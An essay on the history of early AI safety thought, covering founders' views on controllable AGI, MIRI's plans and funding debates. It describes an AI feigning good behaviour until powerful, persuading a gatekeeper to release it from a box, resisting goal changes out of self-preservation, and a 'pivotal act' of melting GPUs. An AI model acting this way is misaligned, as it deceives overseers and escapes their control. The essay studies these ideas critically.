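# Early AI safety founders' views on controllable AGI, and their effect on research and funding

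## What the founders meant by a controllable AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces this definition of superintelligence to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who deliberately left open how anyone might build one.

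AI safety grew out of a worry that people who build an AI more capable than themselves may be unable to stop it from acting against their interests. Preventing this is known as the control problem. One approach is to restrain the machine, for instance by sealing it off from the outside world. The other is alignment, which means making its aims and behaviour match what its makers, or people generally, want. A "controllable" AGI could therefore mean one that people can stop, or one that they have no need to stop because it does what they want.

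Ten people count as founders here because they set the field's direction between 2000 and about 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and later wrote the book *Superintelligence*. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, paid for much of the early work. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists him and the investor Peter Thiel as the key funders up to 2012. Max Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Holden Karnofsky led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety. Paul Christiano ran alignment research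 at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

Not all of the founders liked the word "control". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that almost everybody talked of "restraining" or "controlling" AIs, a habit he called the adversarial attitude. His goal was Friendly AI, an AI whose aims are reliably good for humanity, and he thought restraint was beside the point: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

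### Why they expected a problem

The oldest of the three ideas behind the worry is the intelligence explosion, which comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work will also design better machines than people can. Those machines will be better designers still, and will soon leave human ability far behind. The best-known version of the argument dates from 1965, but Good (1959) had already told an IBM audience, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that what mattered was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

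The self-improvement loop does not necessarily produce unlimited gains. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two opposing effects. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easiest improvements come first. To illustrate why the balance matters, suppose each round of redesign brings half the gain of the one before. A first gain of 10 points is followed by 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If each round instead brings slightly more than the last, the total grows without limit.

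Yudkowsky and his co-authors expected something close to the runaway case. They thought AI lacked insight rather than hardware, so whoever found the right program would already have enough computers to run many fast copies of it. But Burden attributes part of the success of deep learning, the method behind today's systems, to massive increases in computing power, which means that developers used the hardware as it arrived instead of leaving it idle. That weakens one reason for expecting a sudden jump, but it does not affect the case for Good's loop. If the loop is fast, people will have no time to invent safety measures once it starts, which is why the founders wanted the research done first.

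Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so an AI that emerged from a fast intelligence explosion could have harmful aims. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence will reject the thesis, but will then need another word for the planning skill, which is the dangerous part. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not about which goals a system trained on human writing would be likely to have.

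Bostrom's example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can. It turns the Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory, and stops its overseers from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Limiting the number of paperclips does not obviously help. An AI told to make exactly one million can never be completely certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep checking, using more and more of the planet to do so.

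The last idea, which the paperclip story also illustrates, is that AI systems with very different goals would share certain sub-goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008 and called the sub-goals drives. A system can't achieve its goal if it no longer exists, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep operating. Almost any goal also gives it a reason to acquire energy and materials, to become more capable, and to keep the goal itself unchanged, because a system with a new goal would stop working toward the old one. Bostrom later developed the point under the name instrumental convergence. It explains why the founders rarely talked about malice. In the account that Yudkowsky and colleagues gave, an AI harms people by finding a use for resources they need to live, rather than by rebelling. They added that such a system might act benevolently until it was powerful enough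 to stop pretending.

It is unclear how far this argument applies to real systems, because it assumes that an AI consistently maximises something. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and an AGI might not either. But a system that is not a perfect maximiser can still seek survival and resources if it plans well enough to recognise that they help it achieve its goals.

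An AI's drive to preserve its goals also gave the founders some hope. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. Similarly, an AI that starts with good aims should protect them whenever it rewrites its own code. But the same drive would make an AI with bad aims hard to correct, so almost everything depends on the aims it starts with.

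### Four claims about control

"AGI can be controlled" may mean several things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another. There are four claims to keep apart:

1. Control is solvable in principle: some design for a safe AGI exists, whether or not anyone will find it.
2. Research done beforehand can find that design, without an AGI to experiment on.
3. Control is solvable in time: people can find the design and use it before anyone builds an unsafe AGI.
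4. AGI is coming regardless: somebody will build it whatever safety-minded people do. This is the inevitability assumption.

Good's views show the difference between whether a controllable machine is possible and whether anyone will build one in time. His 1965 paper opened by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This assumes that a method of control exists, but Good expected to learn it from the machine, so people would have to trust the machine before they knew how to make it trustworthy. He later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat reports that Good wrote a biographical note for an award in 1998 in which he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction",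 because international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over. Such competition is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a safe machine in time, but not to doubt that one could exist.

The practical advice depends on which of the four claims a person accepts. Someone who accepts all four will pay for research and hurry. Someone who doubts both that there is time and that AGI is inevitable has a strong case for stopping its development. Someone who doubts that there is time but sees no hope of stopping is left with research that is unlikely to succeed. A few later critics, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, reject even the claim that the problem is solvable in principle, so they think no amount of research is enough.

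### Wiener and Vinge on losing control

Decades before any of the founders' institutions existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people might understand a machine too late for their criticism to be useful. He granted that they might eventually understand any machine they can build, but possibly long after it had finished its task. IBM already had a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training.

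Wiener also worried that people would give a machine the wrong order. He imagined a learning machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points even if the country is lost. He compared this to old stories in which magic grants a wish literally, such as the one where a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they must make certain beforehand that they have given it the aim they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Being unable to stop the machine can turn a badly chosen purpose from a nuisance into a catastrophe. Wiener was not confident that the problem could be solved. He wrote that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient,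 but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether people could contain Good's intelligence explosion. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results from outside. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) called this "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time. Over some years of thinking, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to escape.

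Vinge did not expect built-in rules to work much better. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Because this argument rests on commercial and military competition, it is a reason to doubt that AGI will be controlled in time, but not that it could be controlled in principle. The prisoner story also assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, and an AI with the right aims might not. Bostrom later divided control methods into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape what it wants, and Yudkowsky put almost all his hope in the second kind. Vinge left some room for that approach. He was sure that superhuman intelligence would arrive if it was possible, even if every government was terrified of it, but he thought people were still free to set the initial conditions.

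### Joy's proposal, and why the founders turned it down

Another possible response was not to build AGI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for this in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and he expected computers powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030. Defensive shields seemed to him as dangerous as the threats, so he thought the only option left was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

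Joy cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was based on the reasoning that they would be hard to create but then easy for terrorists and rogue states to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. He admitted that his own case was harder, because the technologies that concerned him have huge commercial value and do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. Inspectors would therefore need access to private companies on an unprecedented scale. He wrote that verification would be difficult but not unsolvable. The precedent was also weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

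Most of those who were thinking about superhuman AI at the time rejected Joy's view that "we" must give up these technologies. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the transhumanist site Extropy.org, called it unrealistic. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and favored ethical guidelines and oversight. Yudkowsky gave the fullest answer, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He replied that no such "we" existed, and that if humanity could agree to forgo AI, it could far more easily agree to end world hunger. He argued that a ban on AI would have to hold everywhere, because one success is enough to defeat it, while a ban on cloning does some good even if a few laboratories break it. Even if the United States and most other countries signed up, computers would keep getting cheaper until a hostile state, then a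 faction, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement" could build AI.

He also thought that a failed attempt at a ban would do harm. It would drive projects out of public view, stop researchers from spreading ideas about safety, and give the lead to whoever cared least about it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a mailing-list post from April of that year, illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. He gave relinquishment a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of leaving a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe, because rogue groups would carry on in secret. The overall risk would be 59.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for going ahead openly. On the same figures, relinquishment would be the better bet if its chance of success were above two in three. Yudkowsky's estimate of 1 per cent rested on a general view of politics and on the spread of cheap hardware.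 The hardware argument is now much weaker, because the most capable systems came from a few companies with enormous computing budgets, which inspectors could find far more easily than a project in a basement.

By 2010 the wording was milder. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it confers would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. They wanted research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race, among other topics.

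Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, dissented at the time and wanted regulation rather than a ban. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to ignore the political process. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds, a challenge he said no advocate of regulation had yet met. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that unsafe AI was highly probable without regulation. That is a good reason to look for such a rule, but it does not supply one. Yudkowsky had similarly been asking Joy's side for a workable plan, and neither he nor anyone else yet had one for Friendly AI.

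Yudkowsky treated a ban and a research project differently because a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power to impose it, while a research project gains a little from every donor and researcher who joins. He used the term "selective support" for choosing the technology that ought to come first and speeding it up, and the Singularity Institute had chosen Friendly AI.

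## The Singularity Institute and the plan to build a Friendly AI, 2000 to 2012

Before Yudkowsky worried about superhuman AI, he wanted to build it as fast as possible. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to hasten the Singularity, meaning the creation of minds smarter than human ones. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the deadline but preferred 2005. At the time, he feared nanotechnology, which he expected would let warring states sterilise the Earth, and he saw a superhuman mind as the best protection.

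He proposed to start with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to redesign itself again. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, as they had with Linux, and an industry would grow around it because AI that helps programmers would make software cheaper. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would fund the project and that politicians would not interfere. If lawmakers did interfere, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

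Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided the startup money. Yudkowsky soon dropped the open-source plan because he had come to think a small private team could write a seed AI by itself.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

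Yudkowsky described his early views in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. In 1997 he had believed that any superintelligence would do what is right, because it would understand morality better than people do. If that were true, there would be no need to control a superintelligence, and the only mistake would be building it too slowly.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, as he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He had reasoned that a superintelligence would find life's meaning and act on it if there was one, and that nothing the machine did could be wrong if there wasn't. Then he realized that some people would prefer not to die even if life were meaningless, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a project that respected this wish, so he began to ask how a programmer might write a fallback morality into an AI.

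By 2001 Yudkowsky had named his fallback plan Friendly AI, but in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he admits that he still thought of it as a contingency. He no longer believed that AI couldn't be dangerous, but he kept almost everything he had based on that belief. The institute planned to start coding as soon as it had the money and to share what it learned. In July 2001 it launched a programming language called Flare for this work.

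The important change was in how Yudkowsky thought about intelligence. He had been comparing the human mind with natural selection, and while writing a science-fiction story he invented a third thing to compare, a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without a mind. *My Naturalistic Awakening* explains that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Whether the outcome is good depends on the utility function, the part of the system that ranks outcomes. When he looked again at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled its surroundings with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

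In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that in late 2002 he realised he had to stop and admit "I don't know how to do this yet." The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

These dates are uncertain. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure of the order of the events or the years in which they happened. Burden finds it unclear when the institute stopped trying to speed up AGI, although the institute later gave the date as about 2003. Documents from the time don't show a sudden change either. In June 2001 Yudkowsky was already writing that the future of humanity was at stake, which suggests more alarm than he later remembered. In April 2004 a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), still quoted the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

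Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence throughout these years. The institute's official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But he had come to think that an AI built without a theory of Friendliness would kill everyone, so the theory had to come first.

### Creating Friendly AI

Yudkowsky made his first full attempt at that theory in 2001, while he still thought of it as a precaution. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is limited or believes something false, because such a safeguard would fail once the AI improved. He had also set aside restraining the AI, so its safety depended entirely on its goals.

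He didn't want programmers to write down a final list of good aims, because programmers make mistakes. In Burden's summary of the design, the AI's main goal is to become more Friendly, and it refines its idea of what that means through Bayesian reinforcement, adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in. That evidence includes what the programmers say.

Suppose, for example, that the AI is 80 per cent sure that a plan is Friendly, and believes that its programmers would object to 5 per cent of Friendly plans and 90 per cent of unfriendly ones. If they object, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 18 per cent. Unlike a machine with a fixed goal, this AI has its own reason to accept correction, because correction helps it find out what its goal is. But this depends on the AI's opinion of its programmers. If it decides that they object to Friendly and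 unfriendly plans equally often, their objections carry no information and it will ignore them.

Yudkowsky thought people could design a Friendly AI partly because he believed that human selfishness was a product of evolution, and that an AI would not be selfish unless somebody made it so. Omohundro's argument about drives, published seven years later, weakens this reasoning because it doesn't depend on evolved instincts.

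He also thought that many moral disputes might come down to facts. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller can settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. The example favors his case, since the parties to many real disputes share no underlying aim.

His most interesting reason was that people can already tell when an AI has gone wrong. Anyone who hears about a machine that destroys humanity to solve a mathematical problem knows that this is unfriendly. That knowledge is somewhere in the human brain, and an AI that fully understood it might not need crude rules. I think this is right but incomplete, because a machine can understand what people want without caring about it, and nobody knew how to make it care.

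### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

That still left open what the AI should care about. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should do what humanity would want under better conditions. The word "volition" marks the difference between what people ask for and what they are really after. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Fill in what people don't know. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B.
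2. Let them think for longer. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might, after another week, find a simpler way and prefer it.
3. Make them more like the people they wish they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so it doesn't count as his volition.
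4. Let them grow up together, because people change one another's minds.
5. Act only where the resulting wishes agree.
6. Ask what those people would want in place of this procedure, and let the answer replace it.

Yudkowsky called the scheme an "initial dynamic" because of this last step, which made it a starting point rather than a constitution. He thought anyone who gave an AI ten commandments would lose everything the ten left out. He also wanted a plan that people with opposed values could accept, so he asked what advice careful al-Qaeda programmers would give to an atheist who was writing a superintelligence. He reasoned that the atheist would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him instead not to trust his own present values and to include everybody else's.

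The problem is in step five, where Yudkowsky said that agreement should count for more when more people share a wish, hold it strongly and don't contradict themselves. A clear, strong preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. He also said that stopping something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying it.

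According to Burden, Yudkowsky left several questions unanswered, including how much agreement is enough. He came closest to giving a number when he suggested that an estimate of 78 to 82 per cent of people agreeing "might suffice" for choosing the next procedure. He then began to doubt whether his rules on agreement belonged in the starting program at all. The threshold matters because a low one lets a majority rule the rest, and a high one may leave the AI with nothing it is allowed to do.

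Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity would turn out to be selfish even after all this reflection and might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and that fixing the result in advance would amount to taking over the world. Instead he suggested that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. He also thought the AI should shut itself down if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

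### A hard problem for a small team

Yudkowsky thought it was harder to specify any goal that wouldn't accidentally destroy humanity than to choose which goal to give an AI. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In 2004 he thought that keeping a well-specified goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". But by 2011 he was telling an interviewer that he couldn't give a formal argument for it, because the existing mathematics broke down when a system reasoned about changing the part of itself that does the changing.

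In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, he explained why a small group might nevertheless matter. If an AI could improve itself quickly and then build powerful technology, the goals of the first AI to do so might decide the outcome for everyone, which he called the first-mover effect. He therefore preferred a plan that one group with enough talent and money could carry out alone over a plan that needed wide political agreement, such as a ban. The one-group plan would work only if humans were able to solve the problem at all.

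In essays from October 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a problem often looks impossible only because nobody knows where to start. His example was the AI-box experiment, a game in which he played a confined AI and tried, by typing alone, to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He won twice in 2002 and again in 2005, then lost two more games. Because he kept the conversations secret, the games are weak evidence about AI, but they do show that a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor guide to whether they will release it.

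The first-mover effect conflicts with the decision to wait for a theory. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog argued that solving Friendliness will probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insists on solving it first is unlikely to win the race. Yudkowsky's answer, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, was that nobody is "being graded on a curve", meaning that even the most careful project will kill everyone if it isn't careful enough. Both points can be true, in which case the problem is solvable in principle, but perhaps not before someone builds a powerful AGI.

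The institute believed that only exceptional people could help, so it had to find them. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that it needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. He ended up writing a long series of blog posts, the Sequences, which he finished in April 2009. They covered common errors of reasoning as well as AI. He thought readers had to learn the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments, and that a field that can't learn by trial and error needs people who make fewer mistakes. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, a group blog where many of the institute's visiting fellows first came across the institute. His Harry Potter novel about rationality, begun in 2010, brought in several of the institute's larger donors.

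Yudkowsky thought that making an AI safe required understanding how it worked, and that machine learning methods were therefore unsuitable. He objected that programmers couldn't see how a neural network reached its decisions, and that programs bred by simulated evolution might not keep the goal they started with. In 2004 he had described poking around for "a few things that work", without necessarily knowing why, as a recipe for wiping out humanity. He thought faster computers would help people who worked that way but wouldn't help Friendly AI. The institute therefore did little machine learning, and had little experience with it when deep learning took off in 2012.

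The institute also stopped working openly. From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky worked with a few mathematicians on decision theory and self-reference. The institute published almost none of this work, partly because it didn't want to speed up AGI before safety research had caught up.

Yudkowsky wanted to wait for a theory before writing code, but his institute also funded someone else's attempt to build an AGI. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer with money from Google.

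### Would one project decide everything?

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the first-mover effect, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It tells investors that it has found a set of tools that improve one another, that it will keep them to itself, and that it will soon outcompete most of the world. Hanson thought a sensible investor would be sceptical, because firms depend on outsiders for most of what they use and good ideas leak. His real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who built tools partly to make his own team better at building tools. The team invented the mouse, but its tools did not let it outcompete the rest of the economy.

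Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped his team work but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own thinking would improve its ability to invent. He also pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have very different achievements despite the similar design of their brains.

Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson was about whether intelligence rests on a few deep insights or is mostly a huge stock of knowledge and small improvements. In the first case, a team that found the last insight could leap ahead of everyone else. Hanson held the second view and expected copying and trade to keep the leading projects close together. He therefore thought a small secret team had little chance of deciding the future, and that laws and markets mattered more. Companies have since built models of similar ability within months of one another, which fits Hanson's view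 better. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AI does the research itself, so competition among human teams doesn't settle it.

The idea that one project might shape everyone's future also sounded sinister. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a summary of his position, Yudkowsky denied that he was declaring "total war on the rest of humanity". He pictured a superintelligence that would set better rules for the world and then fade into the background, but said he had no right to program even that preference into it.

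### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Goertzel had once called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years." He stepped down as director of research in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog, and that October he published a long criticism of the institute on his blog. He gave the name "scary idea" to its central belief that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

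Goertzel accepted that AGI might be dangerous, but said nobody at the institute had written down a rigorous argument that it very probably would be. He argued that a mind picked at random might well be hostile, but that engineers don't choose designs that way. He doubted that a machine with roughly human values would drift into not caring about people, or that a human-level AI would leap to superintelligence before anyone could react. He also thought Friendliness probably couldn't be proved. He proposed instead to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study how they behave, and develop a theory of their ethics from the results.

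The institute's writings answered some of this criticism. Yudkowsky's case didn't assume that an AI's mind would be random. He had argued in 2004 that human psychology has hundreds of separate drives, so designers who copied only ten of them into an AI would get a future that lacked the rest, such as one that kept people safe but took away their liberty. In their 2010 overview, Yudkowsky and colleagues also asked for a weaker proof than Goertzel supposed. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't prove that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it could show that the machine was searching for winning positions. They hoped for a similar guarantee about what an AI is trying to do.

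Neither answer shows that disaster is very probable, so Goertzel had a fair point that an argument was missing. But his own plan is weak because it assumes people can learn how a powerful AGI will behave by watching a less powerful one. An AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise would pass every test he proposed.

### Money and the Singularity Summit

All this cost very little. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2000 that most of the money would come from a few large donors, and it did. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the most important donor after the Atkinses. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched donations up to $100,000, and the institute raised the full amount. He joined its board of advisers that February and remained an important funder until 2015.

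In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, more than Thiel had given in the 2006 challenge. The next large appeal ran from December 2010 to January 2011, when Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000.

The Singularity Summit did more than any paper to introduce the institute to people with money and influence. The institute held the first Summit at Stanford in May 2006, and the event brought together technologists, academics and investors until 2012. DeepMind's founders used the 2010 Summit to reach Thiel, who became an early investor. But attention didn't always lead to support. GiveWell (2010), the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky co-founded, announced in June 2010 that he would attend the Summit. He took the risks of AI seriously, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors to do good, and in 2012 he published a much longer critique.

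The Summit also advertised the Singularity in general, including to people who simply looked forward to it. In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the event, and in January 2013 the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

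## MIRI's mathematical programme and its turn to calling for a halt, 2013 to 2026

By the time it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation had handed its rationality training to the new Center for Applied Rationality. In early 2013 MIRI decided to cut back on public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, thought that nobody else would do the technical work, and that mathematics attracted very clever people more easily than essays on strategy did.

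On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended this plan to three people who doubted it. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had asked for the meeting, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, joined him. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and an edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky told the others that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it".

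### Would MIRI build the AI itself?

MIRI's leaders did not fully agree on the institute's role in building AI. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on MIRI's new bylaws, which committed it to research, raising awareness and giving advice, and also to building a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and he noted that few people gave a non-profit much chance of building AI first. He wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked as if MIRI or "a functional equivalent" would build it.

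In October Yudkowsky said that the work did not have to happen at MIRI. But he doubted that a set of research results could make somebody else's nearly finished AGI project safe, because he thought the builders had to design for safety from the start. He expected about 10 per cent of the work to go into the part of the AI that determines its goals, and 90 per cent into building the rest carefully enough that those goals survive self-improvement. If he was right, most of the work of making a Friendly AI is simply making an AI, and it is difficult to do the research without also moving toward building one.

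Karnofsky thought the problem was far too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He wanted it to become a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said this would appeal to him more if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unsafe AGI five years earlier.

The argument over MIRI's intentions revived in 2025, when Wei Dai, a cryptography pioneer who had opposed the institute's plan since 2004, published *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Dai argued that MIRI had planned in about 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI, and that people knew enough at the time to see that this was a bad idea. In his view, a small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden flaw, so the plan was pointless if the team was too cautious to switch the machine on and reckless if it switched it on anyway. He compared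 this with cryptography, where researchers have broken systems years after their security proofs were published because a proof rested on a wrong assumption, even though a whole profession had been looking for mistakes.

Dai also objected that the plan relied on disputed philosophy, would have given a few people enormous power, and would have gone ahead without the consent of most of the world. He had raised the philosophical worry in 2013 in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, where he called it very unlikely that a future team would have complete and correct answers to so many different philosophical problems. In *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, in 2026, he listed "Plan A" as the race to build a Friendly AI first, and said that a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at it.

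Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this in the comments on Dai's 2025 post. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he remembered the plan as making technical progress, building a public research field, and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He objected especially to Dai's original wording, that MIRI planned to "take over the world", and Dai changed it. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's explanation of why the institute existed, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us", from a video posted in 2011.

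For 2013, the evidence mostly supports Dai. Building the AI was a real possibility. Yudkowsky expected MIRI or a similar group to do it, while Muehlhauser hoped to avoid it. The evidence for 2016 is weaker. Dai relies on the lack of any clear retraction and on Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push toward AGI.

Sometime between about 2014 and 2016, MIRI also stopped aiming for an AI that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes and began to think about a more limited "task" AI. This AI would perform one "pivotal act" that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and leave people to work out the rest of the future. Taylor remembered discussions of melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. Dai thought that act would fail because everyone would start making new GPUs the next day.

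The best defence of the original plan came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who was partly playing devil's advocate. He accepted most of Dai's criticisms but thought they applied to any project to build a superintelligence, including a government one, so they counted against MIRI only if there was something better to do. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use embryo selection or cloning to produce more geniuses who could work on the problem. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and he saw no reason why new ones would be different. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anyone could have slowed AI down, which Yudkowsky had doubted since 2001.

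### Why Yudkowsky did not trust testing

Most of the 2013 meeting was about whether an AI's makers could make it safe by testing it. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees, but only for the cases they cover. If 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel are all good, the next item from that barrel will very probably be good too. But a superintelligence, he argued, will have options that no test included, so its later choices are like items from a different barrel.

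Yudkowsky used his old example of the smiley faces to show how this could go wrong. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by making them happy, so it passes 10,000 tests. Once it is powerful enough to mass-produce smiley faces, it does that instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found it strange that an AI could understand people well enough to make them happy and still have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI fully understood the difference, and that it was the programmers who had misunderstood what the AI was doing.

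He also explained why greater intelligence would not fix the error. Reality "bites back", in Yudkowsky's phrase, when an AI believes that objects fall upwards, because it will make bad predictions and must either correct the belief or stop working. Nothing similar happens if a tenth of what it values is wrong. This is a good reason not to infer an AI's goals from its good behaviour, but it does not show that bad goals are likely or that tests are useless.

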